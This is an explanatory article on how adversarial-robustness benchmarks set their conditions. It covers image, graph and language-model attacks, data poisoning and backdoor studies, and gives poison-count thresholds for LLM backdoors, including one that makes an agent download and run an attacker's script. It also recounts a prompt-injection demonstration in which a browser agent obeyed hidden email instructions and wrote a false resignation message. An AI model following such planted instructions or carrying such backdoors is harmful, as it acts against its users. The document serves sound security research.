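# How to set the conditions of an adversarial-robustness benchmark: published settings or stricter ones

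## What a robustness benchmark sets, and two ways to make it stricter

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. Researchers measure how well a system withstands attack, or how well an attack works, using benchmarks, which are shared sets of models, inputs, attacks and scoring rules. A benchmark's designer can repeat the settings of existing papers, so that new scores can be compared with old ones, or impose stricter settings that are closer to real attacks. This choice can greatly change both the scores and the ranking of defences or attacks.

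### What an attack looks like

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described what became a standard example. They took a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and the image classifier GoogLeNet. For every number in the picture they worked out whether raising or lowering it would make the classifier's answer worse. Then they moved every number in the harmful direction by the same tiny amount, 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. In symbols, the altered picture is

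$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the error that training tries to reduce, and ε the size of the step. A person sees no difference. The classifier's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) puts it. Each step is tiny, but a picture holds a great many numbers, and when all of them push the model's internal sums the same way the total effect is large.

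Attacks on language models usually use text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent mode that views pages and acts through clicks and keystrokes as the user would. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* recounts an internal demonstration in which an automated attacker got an email with hidden instructions into a user's inbox. The agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, but while going through the mail it found the planted message, followed its instructions, and wrote to the head of the user's company that the user was resigning.

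This was a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads to divert it from its user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injections from jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do what its developer meant it to refuse.

### Threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. In the panda example, the attacker knew everything about the model but could only make small changes to pixels. In the email example, the attacker could write any text, but it had to reach the agent through the inbox.

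*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals, to black-box, where the attacker lacks that knowledge and can at most send queries and read the replies. For images, capabilities are usually defined by a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the rules allow. Under the common ℓ∞ measure, no pixel value may change by more than ε. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds computational effort, the "can spend" part of the definition used here.

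Carlini and colleagues want every defence to come with such a statement, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, somebody can always fool a classifier by replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Two numbers carry most of the results in this literature. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark for attacks on image classifiers, define the attack success rate of an attack a at budget ε as

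$$\mathrm{ASR}_a(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbf{1}\,[\,d_x \le \epsilon\,]$$

Here D is the set of test inputs with their correct labels, and d_x is the size of the change the attack used to fool the model on input x. The bracket is 1 if that change fits the budget ε and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds within that budget. Robust accuracy is 1 − ASR(ε). At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy on clean inputs, because an input the model already gets wrong has d_x = 0.

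Papers differ on that last convention. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 clean images right and an attack fools it on 40 of those 90. The formula gives a success rate of 50%, because it counts the 10 original errors as well as the 40 new ones. A paper that counts only images the model first got right would report 40 out of 90, or 44%.

The subscript a matters more. Anyone who relies on a defence wants to know how it fares against the worst change the rules allow. Schwinn and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard in most practical cases, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so researchers run particular attacks instead. An attack may fail because it is poor, so the robust accuracy it yields is only an upper bound on the true figure. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found this problem in papers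 that reported higher robustness against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. Those results cannot be right, because the more powerful attacker could always copy the weaker one.

Language-model benchmarks usually have no ε, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "success rate" is misleading for them. The figure is generally the share of attack *goals* met, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, and each goal may allow many attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a version in which a goal counts as met if any of up to K responses passes the judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. If each independent attempt works with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works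 1% of the time therefore scores 1% with one attempt and about 60% with ninety.

### The five choices

Every benchmark fixes five things, whether or not its documentation spells them out.

- The victim: which model the attacks target, how its developers trained it, and on which test cases. Image benchmarks mostly use classifiers for ImageNet or for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Nguyen and colleagues used three open-weight chat models and 50 harmful requests.
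- The attacks. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or optimises against the particular defence. Even the software counts, as Cinà and colleagues found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results.
- The attacker's access. Between white-box access and a bare text reply, Nasr and colleagues place a middle level at which the attacker also sees the model's output scores.
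- The attacker's limits, which include the perturbation budget, the number of queries and the computing time. For data poisoning (changing a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves) they also include the share of the data within the attacker's reach.
- The test of success. A wrong label settles the matter for a classifier. For a language model somebody has to choose a judge.

A published setting is the combination of these choices used in the paper that introduced an attack or defence, or the combination customary in its literature. Image-classifier research has a strong custom. Gilmer and colleagues inferred a common set of rules from well over fifty defence papers, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn test input, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the model errs. Language-model research has no equivalent, and Schwinn and colleagues describe a field where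 inputs are unconstrained, evaluation settings vary and the models attacked are often proprietary. "Use the published settings" is therefore a fairly precise instruction for an image benchmark, but the designer of a jailbreak benchmark would still have to choose which paper's settings to use.

### Two meanings of "stricter"

A stricter test of a defence gives the attacker more knowledge, effort or freedom than the published setting did, and measured robustness tends to fall. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve language-model defences this way. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

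A stricter test of an attack limits the attacker to what a real one could do. Attacks then tend to succeed less often, so the same defence gets a *higher* robustness score. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) argue for such tests in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research is "often too generous with the attacker", for instance about how much training data an outsider can alter and how many queries they can send. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, report that actual attackers "use simple tactics".

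A designer who calls a setting "more realistic" has not said whether scores should rise or fall, because people defend both kinds of change that way, and both descriptions can be fair. A real attacker may study a defence for weeks before trying anything, but may also be unable to see the model's parameters. A realistic setting can also loosen the limits on the input. Gilmer and colleagues observe that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of using subtle stickers, and that spammers compose their images from scratch, with no original to stay close to.

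Restricting an attack reliably raises measured robustness when the attack is otherwise the same, but the score can fall if the attack method changes too. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), a model for tabular data got a robustness score of 65 under attacks suited to such data and 83 under attacks that ignored its constraints. The unconstrained method mostly produced invalid, unrealistic records, and the paper presents the 83 as a warning that a user may misjudge a model as robust after testing it wrongly.

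### An invented example

The following figures are invented. Two defences for an image classifier, A and B, go through three tests. The first is the published setting, a static white-box attack at a commonly used ε. The second keeps the same access and ε, but an expert adapts the attack to each defence. The third limits the attacker to a small number of black-box queries.

| Robust accuracy (invented) | Defence A | Defence B | Higher score |
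|---|---|---|---|
| Published setting | 60% | 50% | A |
| Adaptive attack | 5% | 47% | B |
| Limited attacker | 80% | 70% | A |

Adaptation lowers A's score by 55 points and B's by only 3, which reverses their order. One way this happens in practice is gradient masking, where a defence spoils the gradients that the panda attack used to choose the direction of its steps. The standard attack then fails, although harmful changes still exist within the budget. Limiting the attacker raises both scores by 20 points and leaves their order unchanged. The attack's success rate falls from 40% to 20% against A and from 50% to 30% against B, which would matter a good deal for a paper's claim that the attack is a practical danger.

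The two new rows also differ in whether they correct the first. The adaptive test has the same threat model as the published one, so both rows estimate the same quantity. Every attack gives only an upper bound on that quantity, so the lower figure is the better estimate. A's 60% was an error, and Carlini and colleagues say that in such cases later papers should quote the corrected figure and drop the original. The third row does not correct the first because it measures robustness to a weaker attacker, so A's 80% is consistent with its 5%.

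### Comparability against validity

The argument for published settings is that scores from different papers are of little use unless they can be compared. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, states that success rates "cannot be directly compared across threat models or objectives". Cinà and colleagues say that when researchers choose their own settings, each new attack beats its predecessors in its own paper, with its own models, metrics and query counts. Schwinn and colleagues blame much of the past decade's lack of progress on researchers pursuing better benchmark numbers without rigorous, standardised evaluation. They ask for simpler, reproducible objectives, even if no single paper then covers the whole problem. Shared rules also make possible public leaderboards such as RobustBench, which ranks image-classifier defences. The rules can be informative without being realistic. Carlini and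 colleagues grant that small-perturbation budgets match real threats poorly, but think that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

The opposing argument concerns validity, the extent to which a test measures what it purports to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of success rates is meaningful if the underlying quantities are comparable and the rates are valid measurements of them. Identical settings help meet the first condition but don't guarantee the second. In the invented example, anyone could rerun the published test, get 60% and 50% again, and pick the wrong defence. The usual image rules come closest to describing a situation in which attackers need to make changes no human could detect. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would face that constraint and found no compelling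 case. However, designing a test for validity can make its results harder to compare. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own evaluation procedure and chose an attack to suit each defence, and they state that the resulting numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences.

### When an attack counts as a break

Carlini and colleagues set a rule for attack papers that bears directly on benchmark design. To count as breaking a defence, an attack must stay within the threat model stated for that defence. In their example, a defence is claimed to withstand changes of up to 1.5 in the ℓ2 measure (ordinary straight-line distance). Defeating it with changes that are small in the ℓ∞ measure is a useful finding, because the defence may be worth less in practice than it seemed. But it is "not a break of the defense", because the claim did not cover such changes.

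A benchmark with its own rules will often test a defence outside its stated threat model. If the benchmark allows a larger budget or a more knowledgeable attacker than that threat model does, a low score shows that the defence does not meet the benchmark's standard, but it does not refute the original claim. If the benchmark's attacker is weaker than the one in the threat model, a successful attack refutes the claim, while a failed one leaves the harder part of the claim untested. The designer can still rank every defence under one set of rules, but the table then needs to show each defence's stated threat model next to its score and use the word "broken" only where the attack stayed within that threat model.

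Adaptive attacks mostly stay within the defence's threat model. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence must assume an attacker who knows how it works, even if details such as a random key remain secret. They also argue that few reasonable threat models would allow an attacker 100 steps of optimisation but forbid 1,000. In the invented example, A's developers could not rebut the 5% result by saying that their claim covered only the static attack, though they could object if the expert had doubled ε without saying so.

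## The system under attack: model, training recipe and test cases

Papers that introduce attacks often treat the victim model, its training recipe and the test cases as background, but changing just one of them can greatly alter the results. When researchers re-ran well-known attacks on image classifiers in 2021, one such change cut an attack's success rate from 92% to 4%. A much larger study of graph classifiers in 2026 found similar problems.

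### Four poisoning attacks and their original victims

Four papers from 2018 and 2019 introduced attacks that poison an image classifier's training data without changing the labels. The attacker alters a small number of training images, called poisons, in ways that a person checking the data is not supposed to notice.

- Feature collision alters, say, a picture of a frog until the network's internal representation of it almost coincides with that of one particular airplane picture, so that a network trained on the poison takes the airplane for a frog.
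- Convex polytope spreads the work over several poisons and makes the target's representation a weighted average of theirs.
- The clean-label backdoor distorts training images so that a model tends to misread them, then adds a small patch, which the victim learns to associate with their class.
- The hidden-trigger backdoor gives training images nearly the same internal representation as pictures that carry a patch, while the patch itself never appears in the training data.

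Feature collision and convex polytope make the victim model misclassify one chosen image. The two backdoor attacks make it misclassify images from a whole class once the attacker adds the patch to them.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) first reproduced each attack's original test as faithfully as they could. Their one general change was to average over 100 trials and, for each trial, randomly choose the target, the classes and one of ten trained copies of the network.

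| Attack | Victim | Victim's training | Poisons | Largest pixel change (of 255) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | AlexNet variant | CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-10 again with poisons | 50 | no fixed limit | 92% |
| Convex polytope | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, then last layer on 500 of the same images | 5 | 25.5 | 88% |
| Clean-label backdoor | narrow ResNet | CIFAR-10 from scratch | 500 | 16 | 86% |
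| Hidden-trigger backdoor | modified AlexNet | CIFAR-10, then last layer on CIFAR-10 again | 800 | 16 | 69% |

The last column can't be used to rank the attacks, because almost everything else in the table differs too. Some of the victim models were also unlike anything a developer would deploy. The AlexNet variant in the first row classified 74% of clean test images correctly, while a ResNet-18 with ordinary training reached 95%. Three of the papers described their setting as transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network trained on one data set and adapts it to another. In all three, the second data set was the same as the first or a subset of it.

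### One change at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues then altered these set-ups one component at a time.

| Success rate (%) | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt original | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard augmentation and optimiser | 51 | 19 or 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pre-training on different data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
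| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Architecture the attacker has not seen | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
| Target image flipped | 7 | 40 | – | – |

Data augmentation, which nearly every developer of image classifiers uses, means flipping and cropping the training images at random. Together with rescaled pixel values and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm, it cut feature collision to 51%. For convex polytope, the paper gives 19% in its main text and 12% in its appendix. The paper also states that SGD alone makes models much harder to poison, but its figures support this only for convex polytope. With augmentation and a different algorithm, Adam, convex polytope scored 37% and feature collision 42%, so switching to SGD lowered convex polytope's score and, if anything, raised feature collision's.

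The limit on pixel changes mattered most for feature collision because the original attack had none. It looks for the poison x that minimises

$$\|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

where f is the network's internal representation, t the target image, b the original training image and β a weight. The second term discourages large changes but never forbids them, and Schwarzschild and colleagues print a poisoned cat that nobody could recognise as a cat. Once they replaced the penalty with a hard limit of 8/255, a common one in research on image attacks, the success rate was 7%.

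Some realistic changes left an attack's success rate the same or raised it. Convex polytope's rose to 100% when the pre-training data came from CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes, and did not overlap with the fine-tuning data. Two of the unchanged figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the attacks withstand realistic changes, because convex polytope's original victim was already a ResNet-18, and the clean-label backdoor's original test already made the poisons with a different architecture from the victim's.

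The flipped target tests whether an attack would work in the physical world. An attacker who wants a classifier to overlook their own car has to prepare the poisons from one photograph of it, but the deployed camera will take a different one. Mirroring the target image is about the mildest such difference, and it cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7%.

New training recipes and architectures make the test stricter by replacing the victim without changing what the attacker may do, while the pixel limit, the unseen architecture and the flipped target restrict the attacker. The original figure is still correct, since anyone who rebuilds the original victim will get about 92% again, but the stricter tests undermine the inference that ordinary systems are in comparable danger. Each attack's basic method stayed as published in these tests. An attacker who expects augmentation can design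 for it, so a low score is stronger evidence against the particular method than against poisoning in general.

### Small samples and hand-picked cases

The original papers had few trials, because every trial of a poisoning attack requires training a classifier again. Feature collision's inventors ran 30 per experiment and convex polytope's 50, each time on the same pre-trained networks. The hidden-trigger paper did pick class pairs at random, but on CIFAR-10 it reported only ten trials. The standard error of a success rate p measured over N independent trials is

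$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$$

If an attack's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is 5 percentage points with 100 trials, 9 with 30 and 16 with 10. A comparison with 10 trials per attack could easily rank two attacks in the wrong order, even if their true rates differ by 20 points.

The original tests of feature collision mostly tried to make a model classify airplanes as frogs, and those of convex polytope only tried to make it classify frogs as ships. When Schwarzschild and colleagues ran their rebuilt tests on those pairs, the attacks scored lower than on random pairs: 80% against 92% for feature collision and 83% against 88% for convex polytope. The second gap is about as large as chance alone would produce. The hand-picked pairs therefore did not make the attacks look stronger, but readers of the original papers could not have known that.

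Benchmark designers must also choose the trigger. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 69% to 20% when its patch shrank from 8×8 pixels to 3×3. The clean-label backdoor is more sensitive to the patch's pattern, and its success rate was 2% when it used the hidden-trigger attack's pattern at the clean-label attack's usual size. Schwarzschild and colleagues fix the patch size in their benchmark and let each attack use its own pattern, which treats both attacks fairly.

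### The standardised results

The benchmark tests every attack on the same victims and the same seeded random choice of targets. Attacks can change each pixel by at most 8/255, and backdoor attacks can also use any 5×5 patch. All victims train with data augmentation. In the transfer test, a developer trains a new last layer on a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100, using 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, including 500 poisons. A parallel set of tests uses the larger TinyImageNet dataset, with 250 poisons. The attacker receives the parameters of one network, and the victim is either that network or one the attacker has never seen. The benchmark covers the original four attacks and two newer ones, Bullseye Polytope (a successor to convex polytope) and Witches' Brew (which matches gradients).

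| Success rate (%) | CIFAR-10 transfer, known network | CIFAR-10 transfer, unseen network | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet transfer, known network | TinyImageNet transfer, unseen network | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
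| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The clean-label backdoor is the clearest example of how much an attack's success depended on its original test setting. It was designed for models trained from scratch. With 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, it succeeded 86% of the time in a reproduction of its original test, but 1% of the time in the benchmark.

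The newer attacks did much better. Bullseye Polytope reached 85% and 100% against known networks, and Witches' Brew reached 26% and 32% against networks trained from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many published methods pose no practical threat, while some recent ones are cause for concern. A benchmark that repeated each paper's own setting could not have separated the two groups.

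Small differences in the table mean little. Where an attack had fewer than five successes or failures, the paper puts the standard error at 5 points, or 10 in the TinyImageNet from-scratch test, which had only 25 trials. The CIFAR-10 transfer results also differ between the main text and the appendix. In the main text, the hidden-trigger backdoor has the highest success rate against unseen networks, at 9.5%, but in the appendix it has 4% and Bullseye Polytope has the highest, at 8.5%.

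Averaging over victims also hides large differences between them. The 26% for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 is the average of 45% against a ResNet-18, the architecture the attacker had access to, 25% against a MobileNetV2 and 8% against a VGG11. A benchmark with only one of these victims could have made the same attack look alarming or marginal, depending on which one it used.

### Percentages and counts as a poisoning budget

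Poisoning papers usually express the attacker's budget as a share of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether equal shares make tests equivalent by poisoning 1% of training sets of different sizes. They left the rest of each attack's reproduced set-up unchanged.

| Success rate (%) | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
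| 5 poisons in 500 images | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 50 in 5,000 | 63 | 88 | 10 | 50 |
| 200 in 20,000 | 76 | 76 | 4 | 56 |
| 500 in 50,000 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

Two papers could both report "1% poisoned" and reach opposite conclusions about whether feature collision or convex polytope is stronger. (The 100% for convex polytope sits oddly with its baseline of 88%, which also came from 5 poisons in 500 images.)

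The percentage of poisoned data can also be unrealistic. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the most frequent source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 pictures. An attacker who controlled a tenth of the pictures for one class in a 1,000-class data set would control 0.01% of the whole, far below the shares studied in poisoning papers.

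For language models the problem is larger because the training sets are larger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text, designed to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, so the largest of these saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half had 600 million or 2 billion parameters and trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to do this and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

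An earlier study of this attack let the attacker control 0.1% of the data. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so that share would be roughly 7,000 documents for the 600-million-parameter model and 155,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one. A benchmark with a fixed budget of 0.1% would thus give the attacker 22 times as many documents against the larger model. These budgets would also be about 30 and 600 times the number of documents that sufficed, so weak and strong attacks might all succeed.

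Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests after a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They argue that researchers should analyse poisoning by the number of poisoned examples rather than the percentage. On this view, attacks become easier as models grow, because larger models are trained on more data and attackers have more places to insert the same few documents.

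Later work supports the count as the better measure, but the count alone is not sufficient, because the number needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to learn and on the training set-up. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a fine-tuning backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests, across data sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model over 161 fine-tuning runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

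The share of poisoned examples still mattered in *SilentCall* because clean examples teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misfired on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. An attacker who needs to stay hidden therefore has to use a minimum number of poisoned examples while keeping their share of the training data below a maximum.

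Model size can change the result too. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) poisoned small add-on modules for language models and found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of text with 0.1% of it poisoned, so the amount and share of poison were constant. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script whenever a certain kind of file path appeared. With 32 attempts per prompt, the attack's success rates were 13%, 52% and 93%, respectively.

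The same experiment shows why the specification should include the training recipe. Right after pre-training, the backdoor hardly showed because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive tasks. It emerged after clean fine-tuning taught them that format, and further safety training barely reduced it. In a benchmark of the base model, the attack would have appeared to fail. The choice of trigger mattered as much. With a rare string of symbols in place of the file path, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

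The image results also rule out the number of poisons as a universal unit. In the table above, convex polytope's success fell from 100% to 26% even though the number of poisons rose from 5 to 500. A poisoned document also has no fixed size. Anthropic, the AI developer that took part in Souly and colleagues' study, points out that someone who can get one web page into the training data can make that page longer. Sometimes an attacker can control a share of the data rather than a set number of documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of a common training corpus.

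A benchmark can avoid most of this by stating the number of poisoned examples, their total length, the amount of clean data and the size of the model. It can then raise the number of poisoned examples step by step and report where each attack begins to work. Testing only one number would not show how each attack's success changes as poisons are added. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' transfer test, going from 25 to 250 poisoned images among 2,500 raised feature collision's success rate from 22% to 93% against a known network, while the clean-label backdoor's rate never rose above 5%.

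### Graph classifiers: tuned victims and harder targets

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as the papers in a citation graph, using each node's features and those of its neighbours. An attacker typically adds or removes a few links so that the model misclassifies a chosen node. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluates six published attacks of this kind on six data sets, against both ordinary and defended models. It reports 453,461 experiments, each of which trained one model.

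About 78% of those runs went into tuning. Earlier papers had mostly attacked models with fixed settings, whereas a developer would try many settings and deploy the best. Ngo and colleagues therefore did the following:

1. They divided each data set at random into training, validation and test nodes, in five different ways. (The largest graph had only one division, because of the cost.)
2. For each division they tuned the victim on clean data, and did the same for the surrogate model on which the attacker prepares the attack.
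3. They trained the chosen victim three times and each time picked 50 target nodes that it classified correctly.
4. They attacked every target both after training (evasion) and before it, with the victim then retrained on the altered graph (poisoning).

Each success rate on the smaller graphs is based on 750 attacked nodes (five divisions × three runs × 50 targets). The evaluations they criticize for lacking such steps include that of GOttack, an attack four of them had published a year earlier.

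Tuning the victim model changed attack success by about 5 points on average. On two small citation graphs, Cora and Citeseer, tuned models were generally easier to attack, by an average of 15 points for one combination of attack and model. On PubMed, a larger citation graph, tuning sometimes made them more robust. Because the direction varies, the error from using an untuned victim can't be corrected afterwards by assuming that real systems are a bit more robust.

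The choice of target nodes had a more consistent effect. Most papers follow Nettack, an influential early attack, and use 40 targets: the ten nodes that the model classifies correctly with the largest margin, the ten with the smallest margin, and 20 chosen at random. The margin is the model's score for the right class minus its highest score for any wrong one. This recipe doesn't use a node's degree, the number of links it has.

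A node's degree, or number of links, matters because the model combines information from all of the node's neighbours. One false link supplies half of that information if the paper has only one real citation link, but changes little if it has a hundred. Against undefended models on Cora, three leading attacks averaged 88% success on nodes with one link, 31% on nodes with ten and 6% on nodes with 14. The average node in Cora has fewer than four links, so 20 random draws will contain few or no well-connected nodes, and the ten small-margin nodes are easy targets because of how they are selected.

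Ngo and colleagues targeted ten nodes with the highest degree, ten with the lowest, ten with the largest margin, ten with the smallest and ten chosen at random. Attack success was 9.8 points lower on average than with selection that ignores degree, and 15 points lower on PubMed. The largest drop was for the PGD attack with three link changes per target, whose success rate fell from about 68% to 41%. Even without any defence, the highest-degree nodes were misclassified only 5% to 28% of the time.

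They conclude that evaluations which ignore degree systematically overstate how fragile these models are. This is right for readers interested in hubs, such as the large accounts in a payment network. But their own sample gives a fifth of its weight to the ten best-connected nodes in a graph of thousands, so its average does not describe a typical node either. Results for each group of nodes are more informative than either average, and publishing them lets readers apply the weights that fit their own case.

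The choice of graph can matter even more. On Cora, a citation graph where linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, Nettack succeeded against 30% of targets with one changed link per target, and another attack, PR-BCD, succeeded against 32%. On Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages where linked nodes often belong to different classes, Nettack succeeded against 2% and PR-BCD against 70% for the same type of model. On another Wikipedia graph, no attack succeeded against the defence GNNGuard at any budget, because GNNGuard had deleted every link. This left no links for an attacker to exploit, but it also removed the information the model was meant to use.

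Ngo and colleagues also added a deliberately naive attack, which chooses at random whether to add or remove a link. To add one, it samples nodes at random and connects the target to the best-connected node in the sample. To remove one, it uses a simple score computed from the features around each neighbour. The attack needs no gradients or surrogate model. For one link change on each of 50 targets in Cora, it took 0.2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD.

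This baseline came last against undefended models on the citation graphs. Against defended models on the same graphs, however, it had the highest success rate of all seven attacks in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. The elaborate attacks had optimised their changes against an ordinary undefended model, and much of that optimisation evidently did not carry over to the defended models. Withstanding these attacks is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than their sophistication suggests.

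## Fixed attacks or attacks fitted to each defence: image and graph classifiers

Years before these graph results, researchers working on image classifiers had run into the same problem with attacks that ignore the defence. Between 2018 and 2020, three groups re-tested published defences with attacks designed for each one, and most of those defences lost nearly all of their measured robustness. Benchmark designers can run a fixed set of attacks on every model they receive, but fitting an attack to a single defence may take an expert days.

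### How a defence can stop an attack without being robust

The standard attack on an image classifier is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the single step of the panda attack many times:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_\epsilon\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

L is the loss, a number that should rise as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel, α is the size of the step, and Proj brings the picture back within the budget ε. PGD can find a harmful change only if the gradient exists and gives a useful direction, and only if a higher loss means that a mistake is closer. A defence can break these conditions even though harmful changes still exist.

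Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. Pixels of 0.640 and 0.641 both become 0.6. Tiny changes have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel. But an attacker who raises the pixel to 0.66 gets 0.7 after rounding. The defence has turned a change of 0.02 into one of 0.1, which is more than the usual budget of about 0.03.

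*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways defences spoil gradients and a remedy for each.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as with rounding. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get the classifier's answer, but when computing the gradient replaces the rounding with a smooth function that resembles it, often one that simply leaves the picture unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps.
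- Stochastic gradients come from defences with random steps, such as resizing the picture by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws t, using the identity $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla f(t(x))]$.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs many rounds of computation, for instance to "clean" the picture before classifying it. The gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up on its way back through all those rounds. The attacker can instead search only among pictures that the cleaning would leave alone.

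With BPDA, the attacker has to run the real defence on the forward pass and use the smooth substitute only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a defence is spoiling gradients: a one-step attack beats a repeated one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random search finds harmful changes that gradients missed, a larger budget does not help the attacker, or an unlimited budget still falls short of 100% success. None of this should happen if the attack works properly. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list does not cover every case and so cannot prove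 this. Athalye and colleagues had also warned that the list might be incomplete.

### Re-testing published defences, 2018 to 2020

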